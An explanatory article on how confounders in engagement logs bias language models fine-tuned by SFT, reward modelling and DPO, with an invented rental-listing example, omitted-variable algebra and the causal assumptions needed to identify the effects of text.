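# Confounding in language models fine-tuned on historical engagement data

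## How language models are trained on engagement logs

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word and writes by drawing words according to those probabilities. Developers first train it on a very large body of general text, then fine-tune it for a particular job by continuing the training on a smaller set of examples. For a company that publishes headlines, advertisements or product titles, an obvious source of examples is the texts it has already published and the record of how people reacted to them. But people may have reacted to something other than the words. Guests book a cheap room because it is cheap, and readers click on a story about an election because the election is near. A model trained on such a record can learn to associate phrasing with success that the phrasing did not cause, a problem statisticians call confounding.

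### What a log holds and why firms want to use it

An engagement log records texts that people saw and what they did next, where the choice of which text to show was not randomised. Each row typically holds a text, some facts about the situation in which it appeared, and the measured response, called the outcome, such as a click-through rate (clicks divided by the number of times the text appeared), a vote count, or a booking.

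The outcomes vary considerably between products. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes work at Meta that used past advertisements and their click-through rates, keeping only variations that had appeared at least 2,000 times. Conversational products have no single number like this. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes several signals that Meta tried for its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger: whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes of a reply, reacted with a heart or a thumb up or down, or wrote explicit feedback. Public websites supply similar data. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) gives Reddit votes and Amazon ratings as examples, and reports thousands of datasets on the Hugging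 Face data hub that pair one text with one number, compared with fewer than 50 that pair a preferred text with a rejected one.

Engagement logs are attractive mainly because they are abundant. The clean way to learn which wording works is a randomised test, often called an A/B test, in which chance decides who sees which version. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) observes that such tests are expensive, difficult to engineer and organise, and often infeasible, while historical records already exist and mostly lie unused. Another reason to use logs is that they record behaviour, which can differ from stated opinion. A firm could ask people, or a language model standing in for them, which headline they like, but *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) notes that readers may dislike click-bait and still click on it.

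### Three routes from log to model

Let $x$ be the context in which a text is needed, such as the description of a property or the body of an article. Let $t$ be the text and $y$ the outcome. The policy is the language model, viewed as a rule for choosing a text in a given context. It writes $t$ when given $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(t \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes.

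The simplest route is supervised fine-tuning on successful texts. The firm keeps the rows with high outcomes, calls that subset $D^{+}$, and trains the model to reproduce them by minimising

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,t)\sim D^{+}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(t \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the rows of $D^{+}$. The loss falls as the model gives higher probability to the texts that did well. The failures don't enter the loss, and all successful texts count equally, regardless of how far they exceeded the threshold for success. A more elaborate version selects from new candidates written by the model. In Nie and colleagues' procedure, a model generates several replies to a message from real traffic, a scoring model rates them, and the best reply enters the training set if its score exceeds a fixed threshold.

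Such a scoring model is the centre of the next route, which has two stages. In the first, the firm trains a reward model $r_\phi(x,t)$, a network with parameters $\phi$ that reads a context and a text and returns a single number. It is often a copy of the language model with a new final layer. If each row has its own numerical outcome, the natural choice is regression, which minimises the squared error over the $n$ rows of the log:

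$$L_{\text{reg}}(\phi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - r_\phi(x_i,t_i)\big)^2.$$

With enough data and a flexible enough network, the score that minimises this loss is the average outcome among the logged rows with that context and text. Plain regression on click-through rates has a practical weakness, since it gives a rate computed from fifty views the same weight as one from fifty thousand. Jung and An, working with randomised headline tests, also tried fitting the counts of views and clicks directly. They added an appeal term for each article to account for its general popularity, so that a headline wouldn't score higher just because its story was popular.

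Where the log offers two texts for the same context, the firm can train on comparisons instead. Call the text with the better outcome $t_w$ (the winner) and the other $t_l$ (the loser). The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of contests, sets the probability that one text beats another at $\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,t_w)-r_\phi(x,t_l)\big)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training minimises

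$$L_{\text{BT}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,t_w,t_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,t_w)-r_\phi(x,t_l)\big)\big],$$

with the average taken over all pairs. Only the difference between two scores matters. Anything that raises both scores equally, such as the general appeal of the product, cancels.

Jiang and colleagues tried both losses. Their log contained advertisements for which the advertiser had supplied several versions of the text but kept the image, title and targeting the same, and they built about 7 million pairs from these. A reward model trained by regression on single advertisements was worse than the pairwise model at ranking similar texts, which is what choosing between wordings requires, so they continued with the pairwise model.

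In the second stage the policy writes texts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) shifts the policy towards texts with high scores. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,t)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

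Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model, usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the new policy has drifted from it. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(t\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(t\mid x)\big)$ over texts that the new policy writes. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalized. The penalty is used because a reward model is reliable only for texts resembling those it was trained on, and because without the penalty the policy may end up repeating a handful of high-scoring phrases. Jiang and colleagues subtracted a further penalty for length after finding that the model otherwise wrote overly long advertisements.

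The penalised objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

$$\pi^{*}(t\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(t\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,t)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The factor $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each text by a factor that grows exponentially with the text's reward. If one text scores higher than another by $\beta$, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. A modest error in the reward can therefore greatly change what the model writes, particularly when $\beta$ is small.

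Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses this solution to do without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turn the formula round, so that it expresses the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(t\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible text, which is hopeless in practice. But $Z(x)$ is the same for both texts in a pair, so it drops out of the Bradley–Terry difference, and what remains is a loss on the policy alone:

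$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,t_w,t_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(t_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(t_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, and the step is larger when the model ranks the pair incorrectly. The quantity $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(t\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(t\mid x)\big)$ acts as an implicit reward. The term "learned reward" means the score that a model assigns to a text after training on outcomes, whether a separate reward model computes it or the policy defines it implicitly.

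DPO requires pairs of texts, which an ordinary log does not always supply but a question-and-answer forum does. Loghmani took questions with several answers from Academia Stack Exchange, marked the answer with more votes as the winner, and allowed at most ten pairs per question. In the method's original design, the starting model writes both texts in each pair and people then judge them, whereas logged texts come from other authors. Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning the starting model on the winning texts, which reduces this mismatch but does not eliminate it.

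Real systems combine these training methods. *Beyond Quality* (2025), a study of advertising headlines on a content-sharing platform, applies supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning to a 14-billion-parameter model, using commercial advertising logs. Nie and colleagues use both methods and add DPO only for small, urgent repairs to safety and style. Their main reward comes from paid annotators who compare replies. They use models of user behaviour only to help rank candidates for supervised fine-tuning.

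### What the firm wants to know

All of these methods learn which texts were associated with good outcomes, but the firm wants to know which text would cause a good outcome if it were used. The standard way to express this difference is with potential outcomes. For each person $i$ and each possible text $t$, let $Y_i(t)$ be the response that person would give on seeing $t$. A person who saw one title also has a potential outcome for every other title, but nobody observes those. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) call this the fundamental problem of causal inference in their survey, *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*.

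The causal effect of a text is the difference in outcome that would follow from showing this text instead of another to the same people in the same situation. For a text $t$ and an alternative $t'$ in context $x$, its average is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y(t)-Y(t')\mid x\big].$$

A good policy, on this view, writes texts with a high $\mathbb{E}[Y(t)\mid x]$, the average outcome if everyone in context $x$ were given text $t$. Regression on a log instead estimates $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid T=t,\,x]$, the average outcome among people in that context who saw $t$, where $T$ is the text recorded in the log. Lin and colleagues base their whole argument on this distinction. The two averages are equal if texts were assigned at random, and otherwise only under conditions that a firm has to argue for.

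A text's association with an outcome can differ from its effect on that outcome when there is a confounder, a factor that influences both which text was written or shown and the outcome. Loghmani gives a hypothetical but plausible example involving the holiday-rental company Airbnb. Suppose the company wants a language model to write listing titles that bring in more reservations. In its records, listings with the word "affordable" in the title get more reservations than others. But hosts put that word on cheap properties, which guests would have booked often under almost any title. A model fine-tuned on these records can learn that using "affordable" increases reservations, and may then title a luxury riverside property "Affordable log chalet".

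A causal graph of this example has nodes for price, title and bookings. An arrow runs from price to title, because a low price leads the host to write "affordable", and another runs from price to bookings, because guests like low prices. A third arrow, from title to bookings, represents the effect the company cares about. Even if titles had no effect on bookings, titles with "affordable" would still go with more bookings in the log, because low prices lead to both. All three training methods would therefore still favour the word. Supervised fine-tuning would copy it from the successful listings, a reward model would score it highly, and DPO would raise its probability wherever the pairs set a cheap listing against an expensive one.

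In the rental case the confounder affects the writer, but a confounder can also affect the reader. Lin and colleagues consider a firm that wants a model to stop producing hate speech and trains it on readers' ratings. People who use hate speech themselves are more likely to read hateful posts and more likely to rate them well, so some hateful texts enter the data with good scores. Confounding can also make a feature look worse than it is. Feder and colleagues discuss a forum where users can display a male or a female icon, and ask whether the icon changes how many "likes" a post receives. If users with the female icon more often write on topics that interest the forum's audience less, the female icon will appear to reduce likes. If the male icon is the default and only experienced users, whose posts are popular anyway, change it, the female icon will appear to increase likes. The same reasoning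 applies to a choice of words.

A confounder differs from a mediator, which is a factor through which the text itself changes the outcome. Page visits are a mediator, because a good title leads more people to open the listing's page, and some of them book. In the graph, the arrow runs from the title to page visits, whereas the arrow for price runs from price to the title. Comparing titles only among listings of equal price removes the distortion caused by price, but holding page visits equal in the same way would remove much of the effect the company wants to measure.

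Engagement data can also mislead in ways that are not confounding. Random noise makes the click-through rate of a rarely shown text unreliable, but more views reduce this noise, while they do not correct a confounded comparison. Selective feedback arises when people respond to some texts and not to others for reasons unrelated to quality, as with the chat users in Nie and colleagues who gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a useful clarifying question. A metric can also be the wrong goal even when a perfect experiment measures it, since click-bait may cause readers to click even though they dislike it.

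## How a confounder enters the learned reward

A reward model can accurately predict the outcomes in an engagement log and still incorrectly predict how a new text would affect engagement. The size of this error depends on how strongly the confounder affects engagement and how unevenly it is distributed across the texts.

### Which average the score estimates

Let $u$ be a confounder that the training data omit. In the rental example, price plays this part if the reward model reads titles alone. Assume that $u$ and the context $x$ together cover everything that influences both the choice of text and the outcome. With enough data, a reward model fitted by regression converges on

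$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid T=t,x]=\sum_u \mathbb{E}[Y\mid T=t,x,u]\;p(u\mid t,x).$$

Each term is the average outcome at one level of the confounder. The weight $p(u\mid t,x)$ is the share of that level among the logged rows where text $t$ appeared. If the firm gave $t$ to everyone in context $x$, the average outcome would instead be

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(t)\mid x]=\sum_u \mathbb{E}[Y\mid T=t,x,u]\;p(u\mid x).$$

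The two sums contain the same averages and differ only in their weights. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026), a paper on learning policies from stored records of past actions, traces the bias to this difference. Whoever chose the historical actions may have reacted to $u$, in which case the levels of $u$ that accompany a given action are not typical of the population. For example, hosts know their own prices when they write titles, so their choice of title may depend on price. A randomised test makes the two sets of weights equal because it assigns titles without regard to price.

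### The gap in a linear model

A linear model gives the size of the gap in a single line. Let $w$ equal 1 if a title contains the word "affordable" and 0 if it does not, and suppose that

$$y=\alpha+\tau w+\gamma u+\varepsilon.$$

Here $\tau$ is the effect of the word, $\gamma$ is the change in the outcome for each unit of the confounder, and $\varepsilon$ collects all other causes, which are unrelated to $w$ and $u$. A firm that has no record of $u$ regresses $y$ on $w$ alone. To find out what it will get, write down how the confounder varies with the word:

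$$u=\kappa+\delta w+v.$$

The coefficient $\delta$ is the average of $u$ among titles with the word minus its average among titles without it, and $v$ is the remainder, which by construction is uncorrelated with $w$. (The equation describes which prices go with which titles. It doesn't imply that a word changes a price.) Substituting it into the outcome equation gives

$$y=(\alpha+\gamma\kappa)+(\tau+\gamma\delta)\,w+(\gamma v+\varepsilon),$$

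so the coefficient that the firm estimates is

$$\tilde\tau=\tau+\gamma\delta.$$

Econometricians call this the omitted-variable formula, and statisticians call it Cochran's formula. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves algebraically that it holds for any data set. Causal assumptions are needed only to interpret the coefficient from the "long" regression, which includes $u$, as an effect. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025), which works through a case at the travel company Booking.com, defines the bias as the short estimate, which omits $u$, minus the long one.

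The bias $\gamma\delta$ is zero if guests ignore the confounder or if it is equally common with and without the word. The word looks better than it is if $\gamma$ and $\delta$ have the same sign, and worse if they have opposite signs. If the bias is larger in magnitude than the true effect and has the opposite sign, the estimate has the wrong sign, which the same textbook discusses as Simpson's paradox.

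Adding context to both regressions leaves the form of the result unchanged, but $\delta$ then measures only the imbalance that remains after accounting for the context. A full description of the property therefore removes part of the bias, to the extent that it predicts the price. A discount that the host offered that week would still distort the score if the description omitted it.

Reward models are large networks and may not behave like a two-term regression. In *Long Story Short*, Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021) extend the theory of omitted-variable bias to flexible machine-learned models and to many kinds of causal quantity. They show that an analyst can bound the bias by judging the most that the omitted variables could explain.

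Training on pairs cancels anything that raises both scores equally, but the price of a listing cancels only if both titles appeared on the same listing at the same price. Confounding may remain even when two replies are shown to the same user at the same moment. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) considers users whose aims shape both the prompts they type and the replies they choose. If people who want brevity tend to ask a certain kind of question, a reward model can learn that short answers are better for that kind of question. It will then score replies wrongly for a user who asks the same question but wants detail.

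### An invented log of rental listings

The following numbers are invented to show how large the effect can be. Half of a company's listings are budget properties and half are luxury ones.

| | Budget | Luxury |
|---|---|---|
| Titles containing "affordable" | 80% | 10% |
| Booking rate without the word | 30% | 10% |
| Booking rate with the word | 31% | 7% |
| Effect of the word | +1 point | −3 points |

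In an example log of 100 budget and 100 luxury listings, the word "affordable" appears in 80 budget titles and 10 luxury ones. The average booking rate for these 90 listings is $(80\times 31+10\times 7)/90=28.3\%$. The other 20 budget and 90 luxury listings average $(20\times 30+90\times 10)/110=13.6\%$. Listings with "affordable" in the title therefore have a booking rate 14.7 points higher in the log, although the word's true average effect, over equal numbers of budget and luxury listings, is a loss of 1 point.

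Nearly all of the apparent gain comes from the mix of properties. Without the word, the listings that contained it would have had a booking rate of 27.8%, already 14.1 points above the other listings. The remaining 0.6 points are a real effect of the word, but only on listings whose hosts chose to use it, which were mostly the ones it suited.

The linear formula gives the same total. With $u$ equal to 1 for budget and 0 for luxury, the long regression yields $\tau=-0.44$ and $\gamma=21.4$ points, and the imbalance is $\delta=0.707$, so that

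$$-0.44+21.4\times 0.707=14.7.$$

The long coefficient is −0.44 rather than −1 because the regression estimates a single effect of the word for both types. It gives more weight to budget listings, where use of the word varies more (80% of titles with it and 20% without, compared with 10% and 90% for the other type). Including the confounder in this overly simple model leaves an error of about half a point, while omitting it produces an error of almost 16. If the company had recorded the type, comparing titles within each type would recover the −1 exactly.

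Other training methods also bias the model toward the word "affordable". Suppose the company fine-tunes a model on the titles of booked listings, without their descriptions. The word appears in 63% of those titles, compared with 45% of all titles, so the model learns to use it more often than hosts did. Or suppose the company builds pairs for DPO by matching a listing that has the word with one that lacks it, and keeps the pairs in which exactly one was booked. The title with "affordable" is the booked one in 71% of those pairs, but would be in only 48% if the word had been assigned at random.

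The result changes if the model is also given a description that reveals the type of property. The word appears in 80.5% of titles for booked budget listings and 7.2% of titles for booked luxury listings. A model fine-tuned on these examples would use the word slightly more for budget properties and less for luxury ones, which is correct in both cases. Whether the data are confounded therefore depends partly on what information the company gives the model.

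### From predicting outcomes to choosing texts

A confounded score can be good for forecasting. If hosts keep writing their own titles, a forecast of 28.3% for a new title containing "affordable" is right on average, because eight in nine such listings are still budget properties. The word is useful evidence about the price even though it has little effect on bookings.

The forecast fails when the company starts writing the titles. If a policy puts "affordable" on every listing, the word no longer indicates price, because half of the titles that carry it now belong to luxury properties. The reward model still forecasts a booking rate of 28.3%, but the actual rate is the average of 31% and 7%, or 19.0%. This is lower than the 20.25% that hosts achieved on their own. Never using the word would have given 20%, and using it only on budget listings would have given 20.5%. The distinction that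 Lin and colleagues draw between forecast and actual results therefore applies to training too, since optimising on a log raises the forecast rate rather than the rate the firm actually gets.

Optimisation also tends to favour the texts whose scores are most biased upward. The score for each feature of wording is the sum of its true effect and its bias, and optimisation raises the total without separating the two. Suppose "river view" truly adds 2 points and hosts use it equally often at every price. It scores +2, while "affordable", whose true effect is −1, scores +14.7. A policy trained to raise its score will adopt "affordable" first. The more features there are to choose from, the more likely it is that the highest-scoring one has a large upward bias.

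Loghmani calls this problem "Causal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Much of the earlier work on over-optimised rewards dealt with labels that were people's judgements of quality. A log may record bookings entirely accurately, and the mistake is in attributing those bookings to the title.

### What the drift penalty prevents

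The penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model also limits the damage from confounding to some extent, and we can use the invented log to see how much.

Suppose the starting model is given each property's description and uses "affordable" as often as hosts did, in 80% of budget titles and 10% of luxury ones. Suppose also that the reward model is given only the title, so it adds 14.7 points for the word on any property. The exact solution of the penalised objective then multiplies the odds of the word by $e^{14.7/\beta}$ for both budget and luxury listings, where $\beta$ is measured in points of booking rate.

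| Penalty $\beta$ | Budget titles with the word | Luxury titles with the word | Forecast booking rate | Actual booking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 80% | 10% | 20.25% | 20.25% |
| 14.7 | 92% | 23% | 22.1% | 20.1% |
| 4.9 | 99% | 69% | 26.0% | 19.5% |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% | 28.3% | 19.0% |

A strong penalty keeps the loss small by keeping the policy close to what hosts already did. It also still discourages texts unlike those in the log, which was its original purpose. But the penalty measures how far the wording has moved, and the starting model already uses the ordinary word "affordable" often, so using it more adds little to the penalty. At every strength in the table, the policy moves in the wrong direction, and it moves further when the penalty is weaker.

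Choosing $\beta$ well is difficult for the same reason. Down the table, the forecast improves while the actual result gets worse, so a company that relied on its own reward model to choose $\beta$ would weaken the penalty. A stronger penalty, however, holds back useful changes along with harmful ones. If the company made the starting model by fine-tuning on the titles of successful listings, that model may already contain some of the bias, and the penalty would then help to preserve it.

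### More of the same log

Companies often have logs with many rows, which reduce random error but do not remove bias from confounding. Suppose each row of the invented log records one visit and whether it led to a booking. With 1,000 visits, the 95% margin of error around the 14.7-point gap is about 5 points either way. With 100,000 visits it is half a point, and with 10 million it is a twentieth of a point. The true effect of −1 point lies outside all three intervals, and the extra data only make the wrong estimate look more certain.

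Adding rows to the short regression reduces the variance of the estimated coefficient, but the coefficient's expected value contains $\gamma\delta$ at any sample size. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also gives a version of the formula for the whole population, where there is no sampling error.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, reach the same conclusion for a related problem, where the confounder affects which language model a person uses. For example, someone who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and also rate its answers higher. They prove that, under their assumptions, a small randomised experiment and the ability to rerun the models on stored inputs are enough to recover each model's true value. Without the randomisation, no amount of log data would be enough. Once the experiment has made the estimates valid, the log can still make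 them less noisy.

Their benchmark illustrates this only weakly. It used real summaries of 48 news articles by 20 summarising systems, with simulated users whose hidden type influenced which system they chose. Regret was the average loss in quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, from recommending the system an estimator ranked highest instead of the best one for each article. Increasing the log from 2,000 rows to 20,000 lowered the log-only method's regret from 0.0128 to 0.0123. With the smaller log, increasing the experiment from 20 outcomes to 200 lowered the experiment-only method's regret from 0.0170 to 0.0121.

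That fits the theory, but the log-only method performed almost the same as the experiment, so confounding cannot have done much harm to the recommendations. The log-based estimates of each system's average quality were less accurate. With 20,000 rows, the typical error was 0.048, and a correction based on 800 randomised outcomes reduced it to 0.031. A biased score may still put the options in nearly the right order if the bias is small compared with the real differences between them. The real differences between headlines or titles for the same item are often small, so their order is less reliable.

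### Larger models and the argument about scale

A larger network can fit more complicated patterns, but it is still learning to fit the same quantity. In the invented log, the score that minimizes squared error for a title containing "affordable" is 28.3%, and a perfect network would return exactly that. Greater capacity may even add to the bias, because a large model could find and reward all the subtler signs of a cheap property in a title's phrasing that a small model might miss.

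This has some formal support in the linear case. *Algebraic and Statistical Properties of the Partially Regularized Ordinary Least Squares Interpolator* (2024) shows that the omitted-variable formula still holds for regressions with so many coefficients that they can fit the training data exactly, provided that the fitting procedure penalises only some of the coefficients. The bias is again the product of the confounder's impact on the outcome and its imbalance between the groups. Whether large language models behave similarly is an empirical question. Loghmani's main experiments suggest that they do, since the disadvantage of observational training stayed about the same as models grew.

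Some AI safety researchers argue more broadly that scaling up training on fixed data leaves models causally confused, meaning wrong about which things cause which. Suppose that people who wear shorts buy ice cream on 90% of sunny days and 25% of cloudy days, and that a model's input includes their clothes but not the weather. If 80% of the days with shorts in its training data were sunny, it will predict ice cream 77% of the time. In a place where only 30% of such days are sunny, the right figure is 44.5%. Adding data from the cloudier place moves the prediction somewhere in between, which is wrong for both places. To do better, the model would need the weather or the place as an input, or the training data would need the same mix of weather as the place where people use the model. Even then, a shop could not sell more ice cream by handing out shorts, because wearing shorts doesn't cause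 people to buy it.

One reply from critics is that language models are trained on human writing about causes, including the warning that correlation is not causation. People learn most of their causal knowledge from books rather than experiments, so a model might also learn from text that cheapness attracts guests and that the word "affordable" mostly signals cheapness. That seems right, but fine-tuning on a log rewards the prediction that best fits the log, so even a model that understood the rental market perfectly would lower its loss by scoring the word at 28.3%. Its causal knowledge would help if the company asked it for the effect of the word, or if light fine-tuning left most of what it had learned earlier intact.

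Another reply is that a deep network can work out hidden variables for itself. It might infer something like sunshine from shorts, sunscreen and ice cream. The original paper argues that, without labels or experiments, a model can't confirm which hidden variables are real or what values they take. In the rental case, a network that infers the price from a property's description can hold the price fixed while it compares titles, but one that infers the price from the title can't, because changing the title also changes the inferred price.

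A larger model can't learn from a log of titles and bookings alone whether "affordable" truly adds 14.7 points or the property type accounts for the whole gap. Both explanations could produce exactly the same records, so no compression of those records would favour one over the other. Some have suggested that confounded patterns should gradually drop out as models grow, because larger models compress their data better and the true causal structure compresses best. This may hold for very broad training data, in which the same causes appear in many different settings.

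The most practical reply to concerns about confounding is that further training can correct the model after it fails in use, but much depends on how the new data arise. One concern in the original paper is that retraining on a new fixed data set may simply teach the model new misleading correlations. If the policy uses "affordable" only some of the time, without regard to the type of property, the new log will show 19% with the word and 20% without it, and retraining will correct the error. If hosts can edit the suggested titles and remove the word from luxury listings, the new log will be confounded again.

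## Which assumptions let a log reveal the effect of a text

To find out without an experiment whether the word "affordable" raises bookings, a company needs a record of the confounders, such as price, and assumptions about how listings got their titles and how guests responded. Four standard assumptions from causal inference are enough, but ordinary engagement data can violate each of them.

### Four assumptions and how logs break them

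Let $U$ be the confounders the company has recorded. As before, $X$ is the context, $T$ is the text in the log, and $Y(t)$ is the outcome that would follow from showing text $t$.

Consistency requires the outcome in each row to be the one that the text in that row produces:

$$Y_i=Y_i(t)\quad\text{whenever } T_i=t.$$

One assumption is that the outcome depends only on the text people saw, and that the log records that text correctly. This can fail if a phone app cuts titles off after forty characters, so that guests never see an "affordable" at the end. It can also fail if a host edits a title in June and the log keeps only the latest version, because bookings from May are then paired with words that nobody had read yet.

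No interference means that the outcome in one row doesn't depend on the texts in other rows:

$$Y_i(t_1,\dots,t_n)=Y_i(t_i).$$

Lin and colleagues write each reader's response as a function of a single text, which assumes that other texts don't affect it. Most work on causal inference makes the same assumption, but it fails when posts compete for attention. Suppose 100 guests each choose between two similar cottages, and 60 book the one with a vivid title while 40 book the one with a plain title. If the company gives both cottages vivid titles, each gets 50 bookings and the total is still 100. Randomising the titles of individual cottages would not reveal the problem, because vivid titles would still compete with plain ones. The company would have to compare whole towns, or whole pages of search results, that use different styles of title.

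The third assumption is that no unrecorded confounder remains once the recorded ones are held fixed:

$$Y(t)\perp T\mid X,U\quad\text{for every } t.$$

For the log to reveal a title's effect, among listings with the same context and the same recorded confounders, a listing's title must be unrelated to how well the listing would have done under any given title. This fails if hosts who take good photographs also take more care over their titles, and the log has no measure of the photographs. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022), which estimates how patterns in training data affect the facts a model gives, relies on the same assumption and calls it strong and untestable. It is untestable because it concerns the bookings a listing would have had under titles it never carried.

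Overlap requires every text under evaluation to have had some chance of appearing at every level of the confounders:

$$p(t\mid x,u)>0\quad\text{whenever } p(u\mid x)>0.$$

If no luxury host ever writes "affordable", the log contains no information about how the word affects engagement with luxury listings. A company can check for this problem by counting how often a word appears in listings at each price, but it can't run a similar check for a confounder that the log doesn't record.

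### From the assumptions to the back-door formula

The company wants $\mathbb{E}[Y(t)\mid x]$, the average outcome if every listing in context $x$ carried the text $t$. Writing $Y(t)$ with only one text in the brackets already relies on the absence of interference. The rest of the derivation takes three steps:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[Y(t)\mid x]&=\sum_u \mathbb{E}[Y(t)\mid x,u]\,p(u\mid x)\\
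&=\sum_u \mathbb{E}[Y(t)\mid T=t,x,u]\,p(u\mid x)\\
&=\sum_u \mathbb{E}[Y\mid T=t,x,u]\,p(u\mid x).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line splits an average into the averages at each level of the confounder, which is always valid. The second line restricts each average to the listings that actually carried $t$. This doesn't change the averages if no unrecorded confounder remains, because those listings are then typical of all listings with the same $x$ and $u$. Overlap ensures that such listings exist. The third line replaces the potential outcome with the recorded one, by consistency. The company can estimate every term on the final right-hand side from its log.

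This is the back-door formula, named after back-door paths in causal graphs. A back-door path connects the text to the outcome and starts with an arrow pointing into the text, as in title ← price → bookings. Comparing texts at a fixed price closes that path. In the invented rental log, the formula recovers the true loss of 1 point.

If luxury hosts had never used the word, the 7% would be missing from the table, and the log would be consistent with any value from 0 to 100% in its place. The average with the word could then be anywhere from 15.5% to 65.5%. Regression software would still return an answer. A regression that assumes the word has the same effect on all listings would apply the 1-point gain from budget listings to luxury listings, fill the gap with 11%, and give a positive estimate for the effect of "affordable". The output would not show that the 11% came from this assumption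 rather than from luxury listings that used the word.

The formula extends to comparisons between two texts. In *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) treat the prompt and both replies together as the cause and the reader's choice as the outcome. They average the probability of each choice over the confounder's overall distribution, rather than its distribution among rows with that prompt and those replies. When the confounder has only a few levels, they weight the levels equally, which gives the right average only if the levels are equally common in the population.

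One dataset comes from Reddit, with the forum (AskAcademia, AskAnthropology and sixteen others) as the confounder. Each question and its answers belong to one forum, so the data contain no votes on the same pair of answers from another forum. As is typical with text, the model therefore has to extrapolate, for example to how anthropology readers would have voted on answers to a question about academic careers.

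### Why overlap is hard to achieve with text

Textbook examples of causal inference usually involve a treatment with two values, such as a drug and a placebo. A ten-word title drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has $10^{40}$ possible values. Almost all are nonsense, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the listings on any website, so few titles appear twice. If every title in the log is unique, the company can't compare the same title at different prices.

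The words may also reveal the confounder. A title such as "Studio from $40 a night" states the price, and "penthouse" or "backpackers" strongly suggests it. Such titles may never appear on listings at other prices, even in a very large log. This matters for words that a policy could plausibly use at any price but that hosts have used at only some prices. It doesn't matter for the most literal titles, since no company wants to know how many bookings it would get by advertising a luxury villa at $40.

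Lin and colleagues require only that any text the policy might write had some chance of appearing in the data. They say developers could impose this as a constraint on the model, but expect it seldom to matter in practice because developers often fine-tune on the same kind of text beforehand. That expectation is reasonable in their main case, where chance decides who reads what, but less so for a confounded log. A policy fine-tuned on all of a company's titles will write titles that resemble those in the log overall, but it may still give a luxury property a title typical of budget properties, a combination the log doesn't contain.

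### Reducing a text to features

Since whole texts rarely repeat, researchers compare features that many texts share, such as the presence of a word, the tone, the length, or a position in the numerical representation that a language model computes for a text. For preference data, *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* requires these features to be sufficient, meaning that they capture everything about the prompt and reply that affects the reader's choice. It also requires overlap to hold for combinations of features rather than for exact texts. Data on one title can then help researchers estimate the effect of another that has never appeared at the same price, if the two share the features that matter. In the paper's experiments, reward models became less accurate as the overlap between features shrank.

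A different problem arises when an analyst wants the effect of one feature of a text and tries to hold the rest fixed. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) uses the example of whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. Politeness may go with topic or writing skill, which also affect the reply. An analyst who doesn't know in advance which of these matter may adjust for the whole text. But the whole text determines whether the email is polite, so the probability of politeness given the text is 0 or 1, and overlap fails.

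Gui and Veitch call this failure apparent because the analyst doesn't need the whole text. They divide the wording into the part that reflects only the writer's politeness, the part that reflects only other properties such as topic, and the part that reflects both together. They discard the first part, which makes politeness easy to predict but isn't needed to remove confounding. Finding this wording by hand would be hopeless, but they prove that two numbers per email are enough: the expected outcomes, given its other content, if it is polite and if it is rude. A polite and a rude email that make the same request should receive the same two numbers, so the analyst can compare them even though their texts differ.

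The method also lets the analyst check for overlap in the data. If nearly all emails with similar pairs of numbers are polite, overlap has failed. This check is only as reliable as the network's predictions of the two numbers, because the network must predict how people would have responded to a rude version of an email that has only a polite version.

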